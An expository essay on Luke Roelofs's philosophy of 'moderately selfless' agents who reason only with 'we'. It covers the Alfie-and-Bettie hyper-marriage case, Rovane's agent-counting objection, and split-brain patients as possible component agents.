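# Luke Roelofs on Group Minds and Whether "We" Could Replace "I"

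## What does it mean for "we" to replace "I"?

Luke Roelofs is a philosopher at the University of Texas at Arlington who works mainly on consciousness and ethics. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists two books by them: *Combining Minds* (2019), on whether several minds could combine into one, and *Empathic Reason* (2026), on empathy and morality. In *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* (2017), Roelofs asks whether a reasoning agent has to think of itself as "I".

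Many philosophers have thought that every rational agent must be self-conscious. John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that "can consider itself as itself", and philosophers still often start from that definition. As Roelofs points out, Locke's words do not strictly say that every rational agent must be self-conscious, but that is the natural way to take them. Tyler Burge argued for the requirement outright in 2000. Roelofs thinks it is false, because agents with close enough ties to one another could think and act entirely in terms of "we", without ever needing to know which member of the group they were. Roelofs calls rational agents who rely on "we" where the rest of us rely on "I" "moderately selfless". Such agents need not be at all altruistic.

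### Two first-person concepts

The opposing view, which Roelofs calls the Indispensability Claim, is that some essential functions of rational agency require the successful use of the I-concept.

English speakers express the I-concept with "I", "me" and "myself". It refers to whichever subject is thinking or speaking, without describing that subject further, so a man who has forgotten his name can still think "I am hungry" and be thinking about himself. Roelofs treats this way of referring as the concept's defining feature, which means that a concept someone uses to pick out anything other than themselves is not the I-concept. The we-concept, expressed by "we" and "us", refers to a group that includes at least one subject producing the thought or utterance, and context determines which group. Roelofs takes no stand on whether a "we" thought refers to one whole, to many members, or somehow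 to both.

Rational agency here means the kind of agency that normal adult humans have and that animals and small children lack. A dog noses at a cupboard because it wants food and thinks there is some inside, so it acts for reasons. Adult humans do something further, which Roelofs does not try to analyse, relying instead on the ordinary thought that adults "have reason" and dogs do not. Even a dog with no I-concept is therefore not a counterexample to the Indispensability Claim. A function is "essential" if nothing could be a rational agent without performing it. A use of the I-concept is "successful" when it amounts to knowledge, so a man who mistakenly thinks "I am Napoleon" uses the concept unsuccessfully.

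The claim is that some essential function needs "I", so to refute it, Roelofs has to show that none does. They take the four functions that philosophers have proposed and argue that "we" could serve each one among agents who stood in the right relations. The argument does not cover functions that nobody has proposed yet.

One might also object that "we" presupposes "I", since to think of a group as "us" is to think of it as including me. Roelofs accepts that "we" can be defined in terms of "I", and that anyone who fully grasps both can derive claims using one from claims using the other. It does not follow that a thinker must use "I" in order to use "we", because people can acquire concepts without learning their definitions. For example, the closest thing to a definition of "I" is "the thinker of this thought", yet a child can use "I" before it has any concept of a thought. Roelofs suggests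 that a subject could similarly learn which groups to call "us" from the experience of living and acting in them, before learning to apply "I" or without ever doing so.

Someone who distinguishes concepts very finely might object that the child's early "I" and its later, better-informed "I" are different concepts, and that a "we" learnt without the definition is a different concept from the defined "we". Roelofs replies that there is clearly some sense in which the child goes on using the same concept with more sophistication, and that any theory of concepts that rules this out is mistaken.

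This seems right, but Roelofs offers no evidence about how children learn "we". A critic could also insist that recognising a group as *ours* always requires some awareness of being in it. Roelofs can accept this, provided that the awareness doesn't have to involve a thought containing "I".

### How far the thesis goes

The paper's title makes the thesis sound more drastic than it is. Selfless agents have plenty of self-knowledge, but all of it is plural: they know what *we* are doing, what *we* believe, and what *we* have reason to want. They lack knowledge of the form "I am the one who …".

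Roelofs also does not deny that a rational agent may need some sense of itself that comes before concepts. Jean-Paul Sartre held that all consciousness involves an awareness of oneself prior to reflection, and selfless agents could have this awareness. Nor does Roelofs dispute the view that a rational agent must at least *possess* the I-concept, in the sense of understanding what it would mean. Both views are weaker than the Indispensability Claim, which concerns using the concept. An agent might understand "I" perfectly well but have no need to use it.

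Derek Parfit defended a more radical position in 1999. He imagined reasoners who have no first-person concept at all and think only in terms of streams of experiences and actions, not subjects or agents. Roelofs does not argue that such beings are possible. The agents Roelofs describes are only "moderately selfless" because they keep a first-person point of view, though it belongs to an "us".

Much of the philosophical literature on acting together discusses "we-attitudes", such as the intention that *we* paint the house, or guilt over what *we* did. Roelofs assumes that the we-concept is an ingredient of these attitudes, but doesn't base any argument on this. If the assumption is right, selfless agents can also be described as having only we-attitudes, whereas ordinary people have other attitudes too. All of a selfless agent's intentions would be we-intentions, and all of its guilt would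 be collective guilt.

### From a drifting crowd to a seamless group

Roelofs holds that when selfless agents all use "we" for the same group, the group is an agent too. Comparing it with the looser ways people already act together, which Roelofs has described in other papers, best shows what sort of agent it is.

In the most basic cases, people do not act together in any interesting sense. Walkers who each take the same short cut across a lawn eventually wear a path into it, though none of them was trying to make one. Philosophers call this aggregate action. People act together much more fully in joint action, where they share an explicit aim and each does their part because the others are doing theirs. *Implicit Coordination* (Martens and Roelofs 2019) describes a phenomenon between the two. Suppose news comes out about a brand's shady business practices. A few customers stop buying because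 of the news. Others hear the talk, get the impression that people around them are avoiding the brand, and cut back as well, partly to do the right thing and partly to be seen doing it. Sales fall much as they would in a boycott, though nobody has called for one.

One of these shoppers may give an entirely individual reason for her choice: "I don't buy things made unethically." Martens and Roelofs call this the manifest intention, the one she takes herself to be acting on. Her operative intention, the one that best fits what she does and how she feels about it, also involves her neighbours. She would have gone on buying if she had believed that nobody else minded, and she would have felt let down if she had turned out to be the only one to stop. In effect, she wants *us* to shop in line with *our* principles, but does not know it. Argument may therefore fail to change her behaviour. Even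 if someone persuaded every shopper that a rival brand is worse, each might still avoid the first brand because the others do.

For Martens and Roelofs, implicit coordination and mere aggregate action differ in degree, along two dimensions. Aim-sharing is the extent to which people's goals overlap, and interdependence is the extent to which each person acts because the others do. A hundred campaigners around the world who promote the same ideas without knowing about one another share an aim completely but are not interdependent at all. Followers of a fashion are highly interdependent, but few of them care whether the fashion spreads. Implicit coordination has a fair amount of both, though less than full joint action has, and its participants cannot readily report the intentions that hold it together.

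A group can come closer than this to having a mind of its own. In *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, a paper for the Minds Online conference, Roelofs starts from the rule of thumb that a person who wants something, and believes a certain action will bring it about, tends to form the intention to act. Groups often break this rule. Five friends would each like to go out to the bar together and know the way, but none knows that the others want to go, so they all stay at home. Other groups fail because they cannot settle on one plan, or because each member wants the result but would rather somebody else bore the burden. Roelofs says that people have "corporality", meaning they can want and believe things as a body, when they are open about what they want and believe, able to coordinate, and willing to bear their share of the burden. A village of a hundred people who talk regularly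 and look out for one another might have a good deal of corporality. If the villagers also agree about most things, they form a "quasi-agential" group. If they all want the bridge mended and believe a weekend's work would do it, they will probably start mending it.

Such a village still falls short of being an agent, because nothing makes its beliefs consistent and it has no view where its members disagree. Fixing either problem makes the other worse. For example, suppose three judges are deciding a contract case. The first thinks that the contract was valid and that the defendant broke its terms. The second thinks the contract was valid but the terms were not broken. The third thinks the terms were broken but the contract was invalid. If a majority is enough for a group belief, the three believe that the contract was valid and that the defendant broke its terms, but reject the conclusion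 that the defendant broke a valid contract, since only the first judge accepts it. If a group belief requires unanimity instead, the contradiction disappears, but the group has no view on any of the three questions. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who have done most to develop this "discursive dilemma", conclude that to be a real agent, a group must be able to hold beliefs that most of its members do not.

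List and Pettit think some groups manage this, and Roelofs agrees. A group agent is a group that, as a whole, meets the same criteria of agency as an individual. A court can be one. It may be correct to say that the court believed the defendant guilty, wanted to punish such acts harshly and so imposed a harsh sentence, even if most of the judges did not personally have all those beliefs and wishes.

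But a court acts only through people who know that they are separate people. Each judge knows that her vote is her own, and her colleagues may have different views and interests. Roelofs thinks that any group agent that humans would normally form is like this. A *seamless* group agent would function as an agent without relying on any knowledge that it consists of individual agents. It could still know that it has parts. A person may have to think about her arms to get through a narrow gap, but she does not think of them as agents or ask for their help.

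To become seamless, a group's members would therefore have to change how they think of themselves. Making the village more unanimous or improving the court's procedures would not be enough. Members of a seamless group reason only in terms of "we" and don't notice themselves as individuals, whereas the shoppers in the drifting boycott consciously reason only in terms of "I" and don't notice the group.

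### Alfie and Bettie

Roelofs illustrates the idea with a couple, Alfie and Bettie, adapted from an example by the philosopher Carol Rovane. About a hundred years from now, the two decide to become "hyper-married". They mean to stop using the singular "I" and think only as "we the pair", regarding their two bodies much as other people regard their limbs. They may always remember that they were, and are, two individual agents, but they want none of their planning, reasoning or acting to depend on thinking of themselves that way. If they succeed, Roelofs holds that each becomes a selfless agent and together they make up a seamless group agent. The two possibilities Roelofs defends are therefore, in Roelofs's phrase, "two sides of the same coin". Rovane, by contrast, would say that only one agent was left.

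Nobody can live like this at present, and the best-known cases are fictional, such as the Borg in *Star Trek*. Roelofs mentions that the question could become practical for people who might one day link their brains by technology, or for artificial intelligences with more fluid boundaries than ours. But Alfie and Bettie also interest Roelofs for a reason that doesn't depend on new technology, which is that human agency is already seamless. When a woman decides to stand up, she is not aware of smaller agents within her making the decision. If a seamless agent could never consist of other agents, it would follow that she does not, and psychologists who describe parts of her mind as "searching" or "competing" would have to be speaking metaphorically. If Alfie and Bettie are possible, that argument fails. She could not then rule out being a group by noticing that she feels like a single agent,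 though Roelofs is clear that a conceptual argument could never show that she is one.

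## How could "we" do the work that "I" does for a rational agent?

Alfie and Bettie, the couple who want to think only as "we", can succeed only if they can use "we" for all four functions that Roelofs examines: acting intentionally, putting what they have learnt into practice, correcting their own reasoning, and telling which reasons apply to them.

### Knowing what one is doing

Elizabeth Anscombe held that people do something intentionally only if they know they are doing it. If a man who is humming says "I didn't know I was", people stop expecting him to have a reason. A selfless agent never knows that it, rather than its partner, is doing something, so by this test it seems to do nothing intentionally.

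Roelofs replies that dogs act intentionally too, presumably without thinking of themselves as the ones acting. The "knowledge" that intentional action requires therefore can't always be a thought containing "I". Perhaps the agent only has to keep track of the action in a way that connects it with its beliefs, desires and reasons. Many cognitive psychologists trace our sense of agency to a mechanism that compares what we perceive with what the brain predicts from its motor commands, and this mechanism seems to work without concepts. A defender of the Indispensability Claim could reply that a dog's wordless awareness automatically becomes an "I" thought in any creature capable of having one. Roelofs agrees that this would rule out selfless agents, but sees no reason to believe it.

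The practice of asking for reasons does not support Anscombe's condition, though it made the condition plausible in the first place. In a concrete version of Roelofs's example, someone asks Alfie why he is digging up the lawn. "I didn't know it was me digging and not Bettie" sounds like the humming man's answer. But if Alfie adds "whichever of us it is, we're making a pond", he has given the reason. Only "We didn't know we were digging up the lawn" would end the demand for a reason. Knowing what *we* are doing is therefore enough to separate intentional actions from unintentional ones.

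This reply is convincing, though it assumes that Alfie knows what both bodies are doing. Anscombe also thought that people know their intentional actions without observing them, so Alfie should not have to look out of the window to learn about the pond. Roelofs describes no special relation at this point, so the relations they introduce for the other functions would have to supply this knowledge too.

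### Getting from knowledge to action

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would not explain why he stopped unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which also contains "I". Philosophers call words like "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when.

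In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. Each would learn something by finding out, but it would not be another proposition. A thinker can therefore have complete impersonal information without knowing who they are.

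Roelofs uses a stock example in which Professor So-and-so's trousers are on fire. The professor may know that Professor So-and-so's trousers are on fire and should come off, and still do nothing, because they don't know that they are Professor So-and-so. A dog in burning trousers would react at once, because it would feel the heat. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry makes a similar point about people. A man who sees a full mug of beer in front of him can reach for it without any inner word for himself, and critics who thought Perry required such a word had misread him. Perry's shopper example therefore gives the Indispensability Claim less support than it seems to. But adult humans also learn a great deal from testimony and reasoning, in the form of names and descriptions, and they need some way to act on it.

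Roelofs points out that "we" is also an indexical. Perry and Lewis show that action requires some indexical thought, but it need not be an "I" thought. The conclusion "I should take these off" sets an ordinary person's body moving, and "let's take these off" would do the same in selfless agents.

A problem arises when one member of a couple reaches a conclusion that the other needs to act on. Suppose Bettie works out that the trousers on two of the couple's four legs are on fire, and Alfie is wearing them. Ordinarily she would shout to him, but she can't decide to tell Alfie unless she knows that she is not Alfie. Her decision can have an effect only if it moves Alfie's hands the way her decisions normally move her own.

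Taking off the trousers must be a *basic action* for Bettie. Philosophers often define a basic action as one that a person does, but not by means of another action. Since some doubt that there are any, Roelofs uses a weaker definition, on which an action is basic if the agent does not deliberate beforehand about how to do it. Raising an arm is normally basic, but switching on the lamp in an unfamiliar hotel room may not be. One agent is *motor vulnerable* to another if some of its basic actions are also basic actions for the other. Two agents are completely motor vulnerable to each other when they share all their basic actions. Bettie still has to select the right pair of hands, but people do something similar when they use the left hand to pick up a cup on their left. She needs to know which body is wearing the trousers, but not which one is doing her thinking.

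At present, people can move one another's muscles only through the senses, usually by moving their own muscles first. Roelofs considers this an accident of anatomy. Experimenters have stimulated patients' brains to make them move an arm, or feel that they had decided to move when no movement followed. Other devices detect brain activity and use it to flex an artificial limb or move a dot on a screen. If engineers combined the two techniques, an implant could detect certain states of Bettie's brain and signal to an implant in Alfie's, which would activate his motor areas. The corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the two halves of a brain, already does something like this within one head.

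The implants would only remove the physical barrier. To become motor vulnerable, the couple would have to build on their willingness to do what the other asks, and practise until neither had to ask. They could still be motor vulnerable if the connection were slow or unreliable and Bettie always found Alfie's arm harder to move than her own, as long as she did not have to work out how to move it.

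Two people today might manage this briefly if they were enough in sync. Roelofs imagines that one of them frowns at a man and the other immediately punches him. The one who frowned thought only "let's punch him", not "if I frown, my partner will hit him". But a frown cannot convey complicated instructions, so sooner or later one of them has to think about directing the other. Roelofs concludes that motor vulnerability may only ever be partial and temporary for present-day humans.

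*Deliberation and the First Person* defends the opposite view, that practical reasoning requires the first-person concept. It argues that people have reflective control over what they do and that such control presupposes self-consciousness. Roelofs could accept both claims, since Alfie and Bettie are conscious of themselves as "us" when they ask what to do. An opponent would have to show that the self-consciousness must be singular.

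### Correcting one's own beliefs

A woman who notices that she has added up a bill wrongly can change her mind about the total, but if the waiter has added it up wrongly, she has to show him the mistake. Tyler Burge argues that anyone who understands reasoning needs a concept to mark this difference, one that picks out the beliefs a thinker should revise immediately on judging them mistaken. For humans, the I-concept does this. Burge thinks creatures without such a concept could not understand their own reasoning, and so could not reason reflectively, though he does not claim that they could not reason at all.

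*Deliberation and the First Person* rejects this argument too, because it denies that people have the same reflective control over belief as over action. Roelofs grants that reflective reasoners need a marker and asks whether "ours" could be that marker. It could if Alfie and Bettie were able to immediately correct any belief either of them held. Burge gives two reasons why ordinary people cannot do this for each other. Their evidence may differ, so a belief that one should drop may be reasonable for the other. They can also change each other's minds only through some means, such as speaking.

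To overcome the difference in their evidence, Alfie and Bettie would need *evidential unity*, in which each is automatically aware of the gist of the other's evidence. The gist would be enough, as it is for two detectives who work on different parts of a case and exchange summaries. Each detective then knows enough to see why the other's conclusions are justified. But the detectives have to decide to send their summaries, which takes practical reasoning and requires knowing who is who. Alfie and Bettie would have to receive the gist without either deciding to send it.

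To do without speech or other means, the couple would have to be *cognitively vulnerable* to each other, meaning that each could revise the other's beliefs as a basic action, without first making the other see or hear something. Roelofs distinguishes this from brainwashing by requiring that the change work through reasons, so the new belief would last only while the person who held it remained satisfied with the support for it.

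Implants could open both channels, and the couple's habits of sharing evidence and persuading each other would again have to become automatic. They could still disagree, because two people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and Bettie might be changing Alfie's mind while he was changing hers. Roelofs expects such disagreements to be fluid and short-lived, like those a person has with themselves.

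People today can come closer to evidential unity than to cognitive vulnerability. Two poker players who are good at reading faces and bad at bluffing might each know the other's cards so readily that, on this one topic, they have the same evidence. Cognitive vulnerability is harder to imagine without implants, because someone who sets out to change another person's belief has to intend to change *that* belief, which normally involves noticing that it is someone else's.

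Winokur (2022), in *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning*, considers Roelofs's proposal in a footnote and raises no objection. Winokur finds both relations conceptually possible and thinks that people with suitably connected brains might achieve them. But Winokur argues that individual self-knowledge has an important role for ordinary people, who lack these relations. Suppose Maya believes that climate change threatens civilisation, and Roman, who does not, wants to avoid an argument. If Maya knew her own beliefs no better than Roman did, he could persuade her that she already agreed with him. She would then be what Winokur calls Roman's "epistemic hostage", seeing nothing to argue about with him or anyone else who shared his view.

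Alfie could not easily tell Bettie that she does not really believe what she thinks she believes, since neither keeps a separate record of what each believes. But an outsider could try telling them both this, so they would still need secure knowledge of what "we" believe.

Eric Marcus poses a harder problem for Roelofs than Burge does. In *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness*, he argues that self-consciousness is necessary for reasoning itself, at least of the human kind, and not just for understanding it. He asks what it takes to bring two beliefs together. In his example, Bob is making a frittata for a party when his boss orders him to fly to Duluth that afternoon. For a full minute Bob keeps trying to fish a bit of eggshell out of the bowl, though he already knows enough to see that there is no longer any point. For Marcus, Bob's beliefs come together when he can speak for all of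 them as his own. Only someone who holds all the premises is bound to accept the conclusion, so to draw it, Bob must understand that he is the one who holds them.

If Marcus is right, a disposition to respond immediately to reasons is not enough. A demon could give someone blind dispositions that mirrored logic perfectly, and that person would still understand nothing. Implants that merely passed corrections from one brain to another might do no better. The ordinary use of "we" is also not enough. If Alfie believes that it will rain and Bettie believes that rain will flood the cellar, then in a sense "we" believe both, but normally neither has to conclude that the cellar will flood. Marcus is arguing with Burge, but Roelofs would have to answer that "ours" means more once any belief of Alfie's or Bettie's is available to both as a premise. Thinking of two beliefs as ours could then bring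 them together in the way Marcus requires. This answer is reasonable, though it makes Alfie and Bettie look much like a single thinker.

### Knowing whose interests to promote

Suppose an action will benefit Alfie and harm Bettie. If each person has special reason to look after themselves, neither can tell whether to favour the action without knowing which of them they are.

Classical utilitarians don't face this problem. They hold that everyone has the same ultimate reason, to promote the greatest happiness of the greatest number, and an agent can know that an action will do so without knowing whose happiness it will increase. One person may be better placed to help Alfie and another to help Bettie, but this difference comes from the shared aim, and agents can deal with it if they can turn knowledge into action. Roelofs says that if utilitarianism is true, perhaps we already have the same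 ultimate reasons.

Most people think individuals' reasons differ more deeply. They think a person has special reason to care for their own friends and family and to keep their own promises, and may sacrifice their own life or liberty, but not someone else's, for the greater good. Roelofs replies that relationships change how much these differences matter, and uses two kinds of case to support this.

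Closeness gives a parent or friend stronger reasons than a stranger to promote someone's wellbeing. Roelofs suggests that in a close enough relationship, these reasons would be as strong as the person's reasons to promote their own wellbeing. It may still seem admirable to help a friend and merely normal to help oneself. Roelofs answers that this contrast also fades with closeness, because people can be as tempted to favour a close friend unfairly as to favour themselves.

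The other is agreement, as when someone who appoints a negotiator is bound by the deal the negotiator makes. Two people can also agree that either may sacrifice the other's major interests if a greater good requires it. Courts will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, but people can validly commit themselves to fight in a war or attempt a near-suicidal rescue. Roelofs does not know exactly which agreements are valid, but thinks one generally is if everyone makes it on equal terms and for a significant purpose.

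*Moral unity* combines the two. Its members have an extremely close relationship and have also waived the moral protections they normally have against each other. Alfie would then need to know only that an interest or a promise was ours. Whether two people have reached moral unity is an ethical question, so brain implants cannot settle it. Moral unity might require more devotion than humans are capable of, or a fairly ordinary commitment ceremony might be enough.

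This reply depends more on extrapolation than the other three. Closeness may narrow the gap between a person's reasons to help themselves and their reasons to help another without ever eliminating it. The couple would also have to share their ties to other people. However close Bettie is to Alfie, it isn't obvious that she has as much reason as he does to look after his mother, though their vows might give her equal reason.

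### Alphex and Betex

Moral unity depends on promises, and someone who makes a promise normally knows who they are and whom they are promising. Alfie and Bettie can make their vows before they give up "I". If everyone had to start as an individual in this way, the Indispensability Claim would still be false. But rational agents would need individual self-knowledge at some point, at least if utilitarians are wrong about reasons. Roelofs tries to avoid even this result with the example of two artificial intelligences, Alphex and Betex, who have never used "I".

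Alphex wants an assurance that Betex will honour promises that Alphex makes on Betex's behalf. Both machines know this but, like Lewis's gods, neither knows which of the two it is. So each promises the other that if it is Betex, it will honour the promises Alphex makes on its behalf. Betex's promise gives Alphex the assurance it wants. Alphex's promise is empty, because nothing Alphex does can count as promising itself that Betex will act in a certain way, but neither machine knows whether its own promise is the empty one.

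Roelofs is "not sure" whether this ignorance invalidates Betex's promise, but thinks that the promise would at worst be partly invalid, like a contract signed by a 16-year-old or someone slightly drunk. Even a partly valid promise gives Alphex a little more authority to make promises for Betex. When the two repeat the exchange, Alphex's promise is no longer completely empty, so it does less to undermine Betex's. Betex's promise then becomes more valid and gives Alphex more authority. Roelofs suggests that the promises might become fully valid over many rounds. Children become responsible adults in a similar way, by making choices that they are not yet fully competent to make.

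However, a process can keep improving without ever reaching its goal. As an illustration that does not come from Roelofs, suppose 0 stands for a worthless promise and 1 for a fully valid one. If each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap, validity rises from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488, and approaches 1. If the first round instead adds 0.2 and each later round adds half as much as the one before, validity rises to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and never passes 0.4. Roelofs's description does not determine which sequence the machines would follow. The comparison with children does not settle it either, because children also have adults to guide them. Staying below 0.4 might not matter if a partly valid promise were good enough, but Roelofs thinks it is indeterminate where the law should set that threshold.

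The promise is also hard to word without the concept "I", which the machines are supposed to lack. Either machine would naturally say "If I am Betex, I will honour what Alphex agrees to". They might instead both declare "Betex will honour what Alphex agrees to", and count this as a commitment when it comes from Betex. But then Betex would have to be able to commit itself without knowing that it was doing so. None of this affects Alfie and Bettie, who knew who they were when they made their vows.

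## Would the members of such a group still be agents?

Suppose Alfie and Bettie succeed in making "we" do everything for them that "I" does for other people. Carol Rovane would say that a single agent with two bodies has then replaced the two original agents.

Roelofs's argument depends on avoiding this result. The one remaining agent would use "we" to refer to itself, and a concept used that way is the I-concept, whichever word expresses it. Alfie and Bettie would have become a single large agent with ordinary self-knowledge, so they would not be a counterexample to the Indispensability Claim.

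### One point of view, one agent

Rovane counts agents by counting rational points of view, each of which is the set of thoughts and commitments that an agent is committed to making consistent. A woman planning her week has to resolve conflicts among her own beliefs and plans, but she can leave her disagreements with her brother unresolved, so they are two agents.

In *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, Rovane (2017) argues that biology does not determine where one point of view ends and another begins. Human beings have a capacity for agency, but an agent comes into existence only when a project requires a set of thoughts to fit together. Those thoughts may span a whole human life, part of one, or parts of several.

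Rovane's example is a philosophy department deciding what to require of its PhD students. If the professors argue and vote, a student who asks why a requirement exists can learn only that the vote went that way. If they instead pool all their relevant thoughts and work out what those thoughts jointly support, the department can give the student a real reason. Rovane thinks the department is then an agent. But the thoughts it reasons from no longer belong to the professors' separate points of view. Each professor's life now contains part of the department's thinking, along with an agent "somewhat smaller than human size" that pursues the professor's other projects.

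Rovane finds it hard to see how one thought could belong both to a group agent and to one of its members. She allows one possible exception, based on Rousseau's account of the general will. If a political community existed only to secure its citizens' lives and liberty, each citizen could adopt its aims as a means to her own, and so keep a unified point of view. Alfie and Bettie do not seem to fit this exception, because they no longer have separate aims for their union to serve.

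They also have the same evidence, reasons and available actions, so they share far more than the professors do. Roelofs therefore grants that they probably have only one rational point of view between them.

### Buying bread

The objection has two steps. The first, which Roelofs accepts, is that selfless agents who use "we" for the same group make up a group agent. We explain what any agent does by saying that it chooses, from the actions open to it, the one that its evidence and reasons best support, and we can explain what the couple does in the same way. The second step is that the members of such a group are not agents themselves, which Roelofs denies.

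They illustrate this with a trip to buy bread. Bettie considers whether to get some and concludes "we don't need bread". Alfie judges that she is mistaken, and his judgement immediately changes her conclusion to "actually we do need bread". Alfie is the one near the shop, so Bettie then concludes that they should get bread with the Alfie body. This activates the motor areas of Alfie's brain, and he walks to the bread aisle.

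Roelofs then retells the story with the couple as its subject. The couple wonders whether to get bread, decides that it has enough, changes its mind, and sends its Alfie-part to the bread aisle. Both versions describe the same events, and anyone who knew one could easily work out the other.

Philosophers who defend group agents usually try to show that a group's agency is more than the agency of its members, but Roelofs does not do so here. Alfie's and Bettie's perspectives have each widened to include everything they can call "ours", so the couple has no reasons or available actions that its members lack. This makes it harder to justify counting three agents rather than one.

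A critic might add that "we" has simply become the couple's word for "I". When both heads think "we need bread", the word works much as "I" would for a single creature with two heads. Roelofs replies that "we" can express the we-concept and the I-concept at once. They borrow a puzzle from the philosopher Mark Heller, in which two sentences, one running across the page and the other down, share a single printed "this". The word refers to whichever sentence someone is reading, and one sentence is true while the other is false. Similarly, Bettie is not identical to the couple, so she uses the we-concept when she thinks of it as "we". The couple has the same thought but is referring to itself, so it uses the I-concept.

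This reply assumes that one thought can have two thinkers. Roelofs calls the assumption significant and defends it in other work. Since Rovane doubts that a thought can belong to a group and a member at once, the reply is unlikely to persuade her that Alfie and Bettie are still agents. It does explain what their words would mean if they were agents.

### How many agents are there?

Roelofs could reject Rovane's way of counting. We might first count living bodies, brains or streams of consciousness, and then ask which of them can reason and act. Alfie and Bettie are two human beings who can each reason and act, so they are two agents, and the couple is a third. Rovane would answer that having a human body gives someone only the capacity for agency.

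However, Bayne (2000) argues in *The Bounds of Agency*, a review of Rovane's book of the same name, that her own criterion is circular. It counts a thought as a person's own if the person ought to take it into account when deliberating, but we seem to need to know which thoughts are the person's before we can know which ones the person ought to take into account. Rovane can reply that a person's projects determine which thoughts have to fit together. Bayne's example of a tune running through someone's head is harder for her to deal with. The tune normally has no bearing on what the person should think or do, so on Rovane's account it seems to belong to nobody.

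Roelofs also offers a more conciliatory reply, which accepts that agents are points of view but allows one point of view to contain others. The connections that hold a point of view together come in degrees. Signals between Alfie's and Bettie's implants may be slower and less reliable than signals within either brain, so the thoughts in each brain would form a cluster more closely connected than the whole set. Roelofs proposes counting each cluster as a *component agent*, an agent that is part of a larger one.

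Treating Alfie and Bettie as component agents would help explain the couple's remaining conflicts. Roelofs imagines that Alfie cares more about speed and Bettie more about certainty. Suppose the couple come to a frozen pond. Alfie decides at once that the ice will hold and steps forward, while Bettie, who is still thinking about last week's thaw, tries to stop his legs. She may fail for a moment because he is moving them more forcefully. A natural explanation is that two agents reached different conclusions from the same evidence.

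Rovane might not find this conciliatory. The speed of a connection is a causal matter, and she thinks an agent's commitments are more than causal dispositions. The professors in her department have to talk to one another to pool their thoughts, and she does not think this makes the department any less of a single agent. Alfie, too, is committed to reconciling all of the couple's thoughts, not just those in his own head. Roelofs could respond that anyone committed to making a whole set of thoughts consistent is also committed to making each part of it consistent. We would then use the closer connections to identify which parts are worth calling agents.

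Another worry is that the clusters are not independent enough to be agents. Alfie may act on a decision while knowing only the gist of the reasons for it, because the full reasoning took place in Bettie's brain. Roelofs answers that ordinary people do this all the time. They use words whose exact meaning they leave to experts, rely on other people's reasoning, and carry out instructions. If agency required complete independence, hardly anybody would be an agent.

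A further difficulty is that, in ordinary language, we seem to call only the largest of several overlapping systems an agent. Similarly, we don't call most of a rock a rock, although it would be one if somebody chipped away the rest. Roelofs thinks we can drop this rule for agents. If something has everything it takes to be an agent, and we withhold the name only because it is inside a larger agent, we have only made a choice about words.

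Rovane could defend the rule by asking why we need the concept of an agent. We need it partly to know whom we can talk to, argue with and try to influence while respecting their agency. Nobody can deal with Alfie separately, since Bettie learns whatever anyone tells him and helps to form the reply. Counting him as an agent is therefore no use for this purpose.

Roelofs agrees that this purpose is important, but points out that we also use the concept to explain behaviour. Scientists often explain a complex system by dividing it into parts and describing what each part aims at and how it represents the world. This is a good reason to recognise agents within agents. But a part can be worth describing this way without being a *rational* agent, and only rational agents could refute the Indispensability Claim. The case for Alfie and Bettie is stronger because each can still weigh reasons and reach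 conclusions that the other disputes.

### How close can the union get?

The better the implants work, the weaker the case for counting Alfie and Bettie as component agents. If Bettie could move Alfie's legs as easily as he could, and each brain could access every memory in the other as quickly as its own, their thoughts might no longer form two clusters. Roelofs admits that this would weaken the argument for recognising both the members and the group. They also consider the case where both brains store all the same information. There might then be two copies of one point of view, but Roelofs says only that the question of what happens to an exactly duplicated person is "a tricky one".

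This is a problem for the couple, because the more their project succeeds, the less clearly they are two agents. But it does not refute Roelofs, who needs only one possible case in which the connections are good enough for "we" to replace "I" but not good enough to merge the two clusters. Such cases seem possible, because motor vulnerability does not require Bettie to move Alfie's body as easily as her own. Someone who counts agents by bodies or brains would not even need the connections to be limited in this way, since a perfectly united couple would still have two bodies and two brains.

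### Agents inside a person

The same reasoning applies to parts of a human being. Roelofs therefore disputes the philosopher E. J. Lowe's claim that the self "patently does not consist of a plurality of lesser 'selves'".

Patients with split brains may contain two agents. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum between the hemispheres to control severe epilepsy. These patients usually behave normally, but experimenters can show each hemisphere something different. In an article for the cognitive science blog iCog, Roelofs describes what happens when "key" goes to the right hemisphere and "ring" to the left. The patient picks out a key with the left hand and a ring with the right, but not a keyring, and reports having seen only the word "ring".

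Elizabeth Schechter, a philosopher who wrote a book about these patients, summarises its argument in The Brains Blog's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*. Schechter holds that the two hemispheres are distinct thinkers but together make up one person. The left hemisphere does nearly all the talking, and says "I" about anything the patient does. It may ask "Why did I do that?" about something the right hemisphere did, but it never says that somebody else did it. People normally tell themselves apart from others partly by the one body they each feel from the inside and move directly, but the hemispheres share a body, so neither can distinguish itself from the other this way. Schechter also holds that a person must be able to see themselves as the object of other people's thoughts. Neither hemisphere can see itself as the object of the other's thoughts, so they cannot relate to each other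 as two people.

Roelofs regards the hemispheres, if they are two minds, as promising examples of selfless agents. They know about the patient as a whole, but neither knows which hemisphere it is. In everyday life, they coordinate through subtle cues from the body and surroundings and through connections lower in the brain. Careful experiments can block these cues, and the patient may then do something without knowing why.

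Schechter's account supports Roelofs on the number of agents but not on how they think of themselves, since Schechter says that each hemisphere has its own "I" thoughts. For Roelofs, if the left hemisphere uses "I" to refer to the whole patient, it is really using the we-concept. Schechter's account also allows that Alfie and Bettie might remain two agents while becoming one person, a possibility that Rovane's objection leaves out.

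In 1971, the philosopher Thomas Nagel worried that if a split-brain patient has two minds, perhaps everyone does. He added that surgeons could also separate the abilities within a hemisphere, so there would be no obvious place to stop counting minds. Roelofs is happy to keep counting, and thinks we should learn to accept that one mind is also many minds, just as we accept that one brain is also several lobes and billions of neurons.

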